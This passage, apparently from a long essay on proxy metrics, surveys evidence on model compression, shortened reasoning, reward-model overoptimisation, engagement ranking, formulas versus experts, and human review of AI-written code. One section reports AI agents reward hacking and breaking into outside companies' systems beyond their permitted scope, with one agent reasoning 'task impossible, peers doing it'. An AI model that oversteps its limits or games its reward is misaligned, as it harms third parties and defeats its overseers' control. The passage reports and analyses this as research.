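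Doctors could have corrected some of the disparity, because the hospital also asked them to consider patients above the 55th percentile. The table compares the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with simulated groups of the same size chosen in different ways.

| How the places are filled | Black patients |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
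| By predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
| By predicted cost | 17.2% |
| By predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the simulations left out, but their involvement did far less to reduce the disparity than predicting illness would have.

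### Making a model smaller

A neural network calculates its answers using weights, which are numbers it learns in training. Large models have billions of them. Developers can make a network cheaper to run by pruning it (removing weights or whole layers) or quantising it (storing the weights less precisely). They usually check that average accuracy has barely changed before using the smaller version.

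In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested whether pruning affected accuracy on some classes more than others. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object. They then counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

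| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes out of line with the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Some of these classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains. Quantisation did less damage. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers made 119 classes deviate from the average. The images on which pruned and original networks disagreed were unusually hard to classify. People who examined a sample judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate official label, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the apparent damage therefore affected images with no clear right answer.

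In a second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by about half, while the rate for women rose by 6%.

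The paper concludes that pruning preserves average accuracy by lowering accuracy on rare groups, but its figures are more mixed. The rate at which men were wrongly labelled as blond rose by half, but only from 0.9% to about 1.4%. The rate at which blond people were wrongly labelled as not blond rose by about 8 percentage points for women and 5 for men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The clearest disparity was by age among men, where total errors rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger ones.

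*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) found a similar hidden loss in speech recognition. The researchers removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, then retrained the component that connects that part to a language model. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

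| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 28.1 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 34.3 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 26.5 |

After the first cut, the system needed less computation and was slightly more accurate overall, but it was worse for Black speakers, the group it already served worst. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have approved the change. But the increase in Black speakers' error rate was small, and the researchers trained each version only once, so chance variation in training could explain part of it.

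With eight layers removed, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Error rates had nearly doubled for both groups, so the rate for Black speakers was still about twice that for Asian speakers. In two smaller versions of the system, the first cut raised the overall error rate enough to serve as a warning. Gaps between accents in other recordings did not clearly widen.

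### Does compression still hurt rare cases most?

For language models, the newer evidence supports Hooker's warning about averages more strongly than the idea that rare cases always lose most. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantisation switched between 5% and 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2% because most of the changes cancelled out. If 6 in every 100 decisions at a claims office became wrong and 5 became right, accuracy would fall by one point, but 11 people would get a different outcome.

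*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that individual changes also cancelled out in tests of social bias. The study compared 10 language models with 50 quantised versions. Even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on two multiple-choice tests and 21% on a test of open-ended conversation. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, with no general tendency in either direction.

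*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested rare knowledge directly by asking three compressed models about famous and obscure subjects, and its results went against the earlier pattern. The models still answered more questions correctly about famous subjects, but compression had removed a larger share of their knowledge of those subjects than of obscure ones. On one test, even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong, and the models often assigned fairly high probabilities to the new wrong answers. The results were less consistent on a second set of questions.

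Compression can also make a model's language less toxic. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this improvement in every model tested, though the models became worse at following instructions and failed to answer more often. A developer therefore can't predict which people or topics compression will harm without testing each one separately.

### Shortening a model's reasoning

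Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Every token costs money, so developers try to shorten the reasoning, which sometimes improves the answers too. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model makes several attempts at a problem, the shorter ones are more often correct. A method that used the three attempts that finished first beat the usual majority vote at every computing budget. Training a model on short examples also made it faster and more accurate.

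Very long reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), one model's accuracy fell from 54% when it wrote 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47% when it wrote 12,000–16,000. Harder problems probably prompt longer reasoning, which could explain some of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because accuracy fell almost as much when the researchers forced the model to continue. The best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest maths problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

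Interrupting an unfinished attempt is different from choosing one that finished early. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tested limits on seven reasoning models. With well-chosen limits, costs fell by 39–80% across five sets of questions, while average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point and rose slightly on two of the sets. A later breakdown of one set by difficulty, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, shows that an average can conceal losses at some difficulty levels.

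| Questions | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Middle | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Hard | 61.0% | 56.1% |

The breakdown was exploratory and included only 167 hard questions, but other experiments support it. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that tasks that normally need long reasoning lose the most accuracy when developers cut the token budget. Giving a model several tasks at once seems to have a similar effect, so an office that saves money by putting many cases in one request could lose accuracy on the difficult ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models had more trouble answering from incomplete reasoning in languages with little training data, such as Swahili.

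A tight token limit can reverse a ranking of models. Of the six models compared in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the one that was most accurate without a limit scored an average of 92.2%, but only 0.1% when limited to 1,000 tokens. The model that was least accurate without a limit did best with the same 1,000-token limit on the easiest set of maths problems, because it wrote shorter solutions to them.

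Routine cases could hide such a loss, as may have happened with Klarna's satisfaction scores. Suppose an office has 900 routine cases and 100 hard ones, and a token limit leaves accuracy on routine cases at 95% but cuts accuracy on hard cases from 80% to 60%. In this invented example, overall accuracy falls only from 93.5% to 91.5%, while wrong decisions in hard cases rise from 20 to 40.

Shorter reasoning can also affect qualities that accuracy tests don't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of shortening reasoning. One reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, while slightly improving multilingual accuracy and the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions. Another mainly lowered multilingual accuracy.

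The researchers then trained a version to write less while preserving these qualities. It cut reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses, and the same approach improved all three qualities in a different model. This fits the theory that optimisation sacrifices qualities the proxy omits, and suggests that developers can sometimes avoid the loss by adding them to the training objective.

Their study also contains a small example of how a combined score can mislead. To compare methods, Zeng and colleagues calculated

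efficiency = (new score / old score)² × √(old length / new length)

and treated any result above 1 as a net benefit. One pruned model's share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, yet its safety efficiency was 1.02. By the formula, its reasoning must have been about half as long as before, which was enough to offset the loss of safety. The researchers reported the raw scores too, so a careful reader can see the problem. A manager who saw only the efficiency figure would think that the model had improved.

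### Rewarding a score in place of human judgement

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. Asking people to judge every answer would be too slow and expensive, so the score is a proxy for their judgement.

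In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. They replaced human judges with a large, fixed reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model. Because the gold model defined what counted as good in the experiment, they could measure the true reward at every stage without human judges.

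Answers were optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the answers become ones that the original model would rarely have produced. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers plotted the true reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted well:

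Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The constant α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit fades. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

True reward starts to fall where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), and the whole improvement is gone when d reaches twice that value. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where e is about 2.72, and the improvement is gone when d reaches e times that value.

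The table works through best-of-n with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| About 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Optimising the proxy works well at first, and choosing from four answers gives nearly two-thirds of the maximum benefit. Choosing from 60,000 requires generating 15,000 times as many answers and is hardly any better. The proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, as in the example of the office that optimised only speed and low cost.

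The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Using larger reward models or training them on more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

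They also tested a common precaution, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In their experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true reward available at a given distance. Collecting fresh human comparisons and retraining the reward model along the way looks more promising. If each round behaves like the first, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final reward. This gain is calculated from the fitted curve, and the researchers did not test it.

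The gold model makes the experiment possible but also limits what it can show. It was similar in design to the proxies, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Human judgements can also differ from what people really want, and the experiment could not measure that difference.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed the result for methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, these methods' results fitted the same curve as those from reinforcement learning. Correcting for the models' preference for long answers didn't solve the problem.

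*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as in the 2022 experiment, and much smaller proxies. It found that performance is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing without more data, and more data helps only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, but improves performance by only about 41%, even if K is large enough. This law describes a plateau, whereas the 2022 curves turn downwards. Both imply that computing power spent on optimisation cannot make up for a lack of information about what people want.

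### Current models that pursue the score

Today's leading models work as agents that carry out long tasks, and developers reward them partly for finishing those tasks or passing automatic tests. An agent can earn the reward without doing the job properly, for example by writing code that passes its tests but that an experienced programmer would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames this type of training for several faults in current models, including cheating on evaluations, overconfidence and flattery. In his main example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, one agent recognised in its written reasoning that the attack was outside the permitted scope, then gave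 two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it."

Acemoglu also cites Anthropic's analysis, which attributed break-ins by the company's own models to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real.

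These incidents are good evidence that capable models sometimes pursue a task past the limits their developers intended, but weaker evidence of why. Acemoglu suspects that repeated training on narrow scores distorts a model's behaviour more generally, though he accepts that nobody can be sure. Testing his explanation would require training otherwise similar models on different rewards and comparing how often they exceed such limits.

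Bad behaviour can also have causes other than a bad score. Maier and colleagues point out that training never satisfies its objective perfectly, even when developers choose the right one. They give the example of a program that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. It may come to rely on the leaves in the background and then fail when an insect appears somewhere else. The score sensibly rewarded correct identification, but the program did not learn from its examples to separate insects from leaves. More varied pictures would remedy this, whereas changing the score would do little.

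### Ranking posts by what people click

Social media companies want to show people posts they value, but they seldom ask users directly which posts those are. Instead they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely someone is to reply to a post, share it or linger on it. Engagement is easy to record and often reflects real interest, but people also react to posts that annoy them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well the proxy worked on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

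The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much responses normally vary. Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, so the proxy served the goal slightly better than showing the newest tweets did. But they rated the algorithm's choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Reading these tweets made people feel worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so all of this would have counted as success by the company's usual measure.

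Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So stated preferences are an imperfect proxy too, at least if the goal includes exposing people to views they disagree with. But a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

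The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered one algorithm over two weeks in 2023. It also measured immediate reactions, whereas an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite lasted up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' hostility towards political opponents.

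Over longer periods, even the comparison with recent tweets becomes less clear, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and writers learn to produce what it promotes. The newest tweets from followed accounts already reflect years of engagement ranking. If ranking has made those tweets angrier too, the audit underestimated its total effect.

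## When does a number judge better than a person?

Hospital targets, cost predictions and engagement rankings all failed in ways that a careful person reading individual cases might have noticed. But people judging without a formula also make mistakes, and Muller's preference for experienced judgement is sound only if those mistakes are fewer or less serious. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for decades, giving both the same information, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

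### Experts and formulas

In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms an overall opinion, such as whether a patient will need hospital treatment within a year. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, for instance by adding points for age and earlier admissions. Researchers then compare both sets of forecasts with what happened.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinical predictions, made by people, with mechanical predictions, made by formula. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical predictions were substantially better in only 6–16%. In roughly half of the studies, neither had a clear advantage, and in such cases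 the formula is still preferable if it costs less to use.

The pattern held across different tasks and kinds of data, including for experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. One likely explanation is that people are good at gathering information but poor at combining many pieces of it. If so, an interviewer's rating may be more useful as one input to a formula than as a reason to overrule it.

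Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The pooled results support this, though the two methods often performed about equally well.

### Noise

Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, either between people or by one person on different days. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) how an insurance company gave identical cases to several underwriters, who set the price of a policy. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10% of their average, but the median difference was 55%. If two prices averaged $10,000, a 55% difference would mean that one underwriter charged about $7,250 and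 the other about $12,750. Other experts also disagree about identical cases, including programmers who review the same code.

Bias, in the statistical sense, is an average error in one direction. For numerical estimates of a single case, the two combine as follows, with noise measured as the standard deviation of the estimates:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

In an invented example, a claimant's injury should score 50 on a 100-point scale. Caseworkers' scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so their average squared error is 100. A formula always gives 56, so its squared error is 36. The formula does better, despite always scoring too high, because it avoids the large misses that individual caseworkers sometimes make. Averaging three caseworkers' scores would do slightly better still, with an average squared error of about 33 if their errors are independent, but it would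 take three times as much staff time as a single caseworker's score.

However, a formula's errors are harder to escape. A claimant who gets a harsh caseworker may get a fairer one on appeal, but running the same formula again gives the same answer. In Michigan, the fraud system repeated its mistake about averaged earnings thousands of times.

### Bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant or hold them in jail until trial. Much of this decision is a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to make that forecast from New York City court records and compared it with the judges.

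Comparing a program's decisions with judges' decisions is difficult because researchers see outcomes only for the defendants judges released. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody can check directly whether a program would have been right to release them. Looking at released defendants with similar records may not help, because a judge might have jailed someone for threatening behaviour in court that the records don't mention. The jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than their records suggest, and a program that recommended releasing them would seem better than it is.

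Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency. Courts assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they knew, and had the program choose the riskiest to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The table illustrates the method with invented figures for 100 defendants in each row.

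| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Released people who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judges, then the program jails 10 more | 20 | 80 | 11 |

The program jails as many people as the strict judges do, but 11 people miss court instead of 14. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done. But the method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did. Any simulation that frees people whom even the lenient judges jailed has to estimate how those people would behave.

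In one of the paper's simulations of a full policy, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without any change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 people in jail and 400 crimes, it could reduce crimes to about 301 or the number in jail to 581, or reduce both by smaller amounts. The choice depends on how bad it is to jail someone compared with suffering a crime, which forecasting can't determine.

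"Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges might reasonably have cared about other things too, such as violence or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. This makes it much harder to argue that the judges were simply pursuing a different goal. But these results come from simulations, and in a working court the judges could overrule the program.

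### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied that kind of overruling in 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on an online questionnaire. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so the firms had good reason to care about retention. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%.

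A manager who overrules the test by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one may have learned something valuable in the interview, or may be biased or mistaken. These explanations can be told apart by comparing managers, but not from a single case. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so most often should have hired better workers.

The researchers counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one but not the higher-rated one. They divided the total by the highest number possible in that group of applicants to get the exception rate. Suppose three greens and two lower-rated yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The hired yellow was chosen ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average rate in the study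 was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions got workse results, not better ones.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) had hires whose job tenures were 6–7% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues also found that green applicants whom managers had passed over for a lower-rated red one, then hired in a later month, stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired first.

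Output per hour, available for about a quarter of the workers, showed no sign that managers were choosing workers who would stay for less time but be more productive.

The data include hires but not job offers. This is an important gap, because a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored them. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as hires, where this confusion is less likely. The study also doesn't show that managers should never make exceptions, since those who make few may be choosing the right ones. Hoffman and colleagues warn that judgement may be worth more in complex jobs, and cite evidence that reviewers of scientific proposals notice value that CVs and other metrics don't capture.

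### Diagnosis by current AI

The hiring test only combined answers to fixed questions. Some current AI systems also select the questions, the part of the work that people seemed to do better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on one such system, MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI models receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts to choose questions about the patient's history, order tests based on the answers, and revise its hypotheses as results arrive.

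Researchers tested the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The South Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives its accuracy as 83%, compared with 22% for doctors without reference materials and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and web searches. On emergency department cases, the tool scored 80% and doctors 47%.

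The doctors were generalists, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The doctors' working conditions also mattered. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier version of the test in which doctors got 19.9% right without search engines, textbooks or help from colleagues. The 36% is therefore the fairer comparison, and the system's lead is still very large. The emergency cases are probably the better guide to ordinary practice, and the system led by 33 percentage points on those.

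This result is direct evidence about diagnostic accuracy, which is one part of decision quality. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A person working with an algorithm could in principle do better than either alone, because each might catch the other's errors. In Meehl's famous example, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. However, people may also think they have found such an exception when they haven't.

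An example with invented figures shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right, and a reviewer reverses 20 of the 100 decisions. A reversal is right only if the algorithm was wrong.

| How well the reviewer finds errors | Errors corrected | Good decisions spoiled | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 4 | 16 | 68 |
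| Twice as well as chance | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| Three times as well as chance | 12 | 8 | 84 |

The reviewer in the middle row spots errors better than chance but still makes the decisions worse. To improve them, the reviewer must be right in more than half of the reversals, which here means picking out errors at more than 2.5 times the rate of chance. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to ten times the rate of chance.

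Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% may have known something useful. A court that let only those judges override the algorithm might beat the algorithm alone, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

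*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to help when people alone did better than the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they do not cover current models. It is harder for a reviewer to improve on a more accurate model by reversing its decisions, although such a model may also be better at explaining what the reviewer has missed.

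A recommendation can also change decisions without making people better informed. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. The pattern is consistent with judges using the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, since they can point to it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. This might be good if fear of blame had led judges to jail too many people, but a judge who relies on the algorithm for protection is not an independent check on it.

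### How far the case for formulas reaches

The formulas in these studies did better than people at forecasting outcomes that researchers could then check. An efficiency indicator doesn't forecast an outcome. Grove and colleagues studied how to combine evidence about a case, not whether faster decisions are better, so their results don't support judging an office by minutes per case.

A formula that predicts well may stop doing so once people have a reason to influence its inputs, as job applicants would if they learned which answers earn a green rating. Inputs that are much harder to change, such as a defendant's age, are safer. Tests on old records can't reveal this loss of accuracy, so an office that attaches rewards to a score needs to test it again afterwards.

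The agreed outcome may also leave out much of what people value. A forecast of missed court dates, which are easy to record, does not include the job or home a defendant may lose while waiting in jail. A formula that accurately predicts the wrong outcome can still do harm, as with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness.

### When to prefer a formula

A formula should normally make the decision, or at least set the default, when people agree on the outcome and can observe it later in a fair sample of cases. There should be many similar past cases to learn from, and the people affected should have little power to manipulate the inputs. The formula should also have done better in a test on new cases than the people who would otherwise decide. Predicting which patients will miss an appointment can meet all these conditions. A clinic that relies on a receptionist's hunches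 instead of a formula would then probably waste more appointments.

Asylum decisions do not meet the conditions under which a number judges better than a person. When a refugee is allowed to stay, officials can't observe what would have happened if the refugee had been sent back, and they seldom learn what happened to people who were. A formula trained on past decisions instead of outcomes would learn to imitate officials, including their shared mistakes. A claim may also depend on a fact that no earlier case contained. A person should decide such cases, even though two caseworkers may disagree about the same claim.

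Many decisions fall between these examples, and an office can divide the work. A caseworker can interview the claimant and rate specific points, such as how severe an injury is, and a fixed rule can then combine the ratings. Research on prediction best supports this division, in which people gather the information and a formula weighs it. Where no tested rule exists, a second caseworker can judge the claim without seeing the first one's answer. Averaging the two judgments reduces noise but doesn't correct any bias the caseworkers share.

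## What does qualitative review find that the numbers miss?

In the bail and hiring studies, researchers could compare people and formulas by an outcome that became known later. Much work has no single outcome like that, so someone has to read it to judge it. In a few cases, people have judged the same work both by automatic measures and by reading it, and the most detailed of these comparisons come from software.

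### Code that passes its tests

The programmers who maintain an open-source software project, called maintainers, read each proposed change (a patch) and decide whether to merge it. Researchers usually score AI coding agents by running automatic tests that check what the patched code does, which takes less work than having maintainers review each patch.

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without further work.

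Eleven of the 15 had also failed the tests, which makes that result less striking. Only the other four can show what the tests missed.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
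| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests usually did the main job, but they had the other faults about as often as those that failed. However, four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, about 6% of samples that size would still contain none that were.

METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, which suggests that the agent had done a useful part of the work. What it achieved falls somewhere between a score of zero and a score of 38%.

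### Asking the maintainers

For its next, larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four real maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source code that AI companies widely used to report progress. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. In the main comparison, it counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

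Reviewers are noisy, so METR also had to find out how often they turn down acceptable work. It gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The maintainers' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. The averages in the first row of the table follow from these two gaps.

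| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human patches already merged | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so chance alone could easily have moved it to 55%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 points, or to 81%, which would make it about 30. METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches that their own projects had merged. If they favoured those, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too large. Even with a true baseline of 50%, the adjusted gap would be about 12 points.

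Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored a project's conventions. Others failed outright because they broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that these estimates require extrapolating beyond most of the data.

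The review differed from normal code review in ways that could have made the models' results worse or better. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a common fault in the earlier study. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. It also found signs that the gap was widening over time, but these depended on which models it included.

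### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

The newest model in that study dates from 2025. Through mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes no repeat of the study with newer models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a set of tasks from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

To build FrontierCode, maintainers wrote down what they would look for in a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided which faults would block a merge and which would only lower the score. The grading combines ordinary tests, limits on how much code a patch may change, and a language model that rates qualities such as readability. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, since a test that passes before the repair can't detect the fault.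 Each task's author then tries to cheat the grading with a deliberately bad solution, and checks that the grading accepts a good but unusual one.

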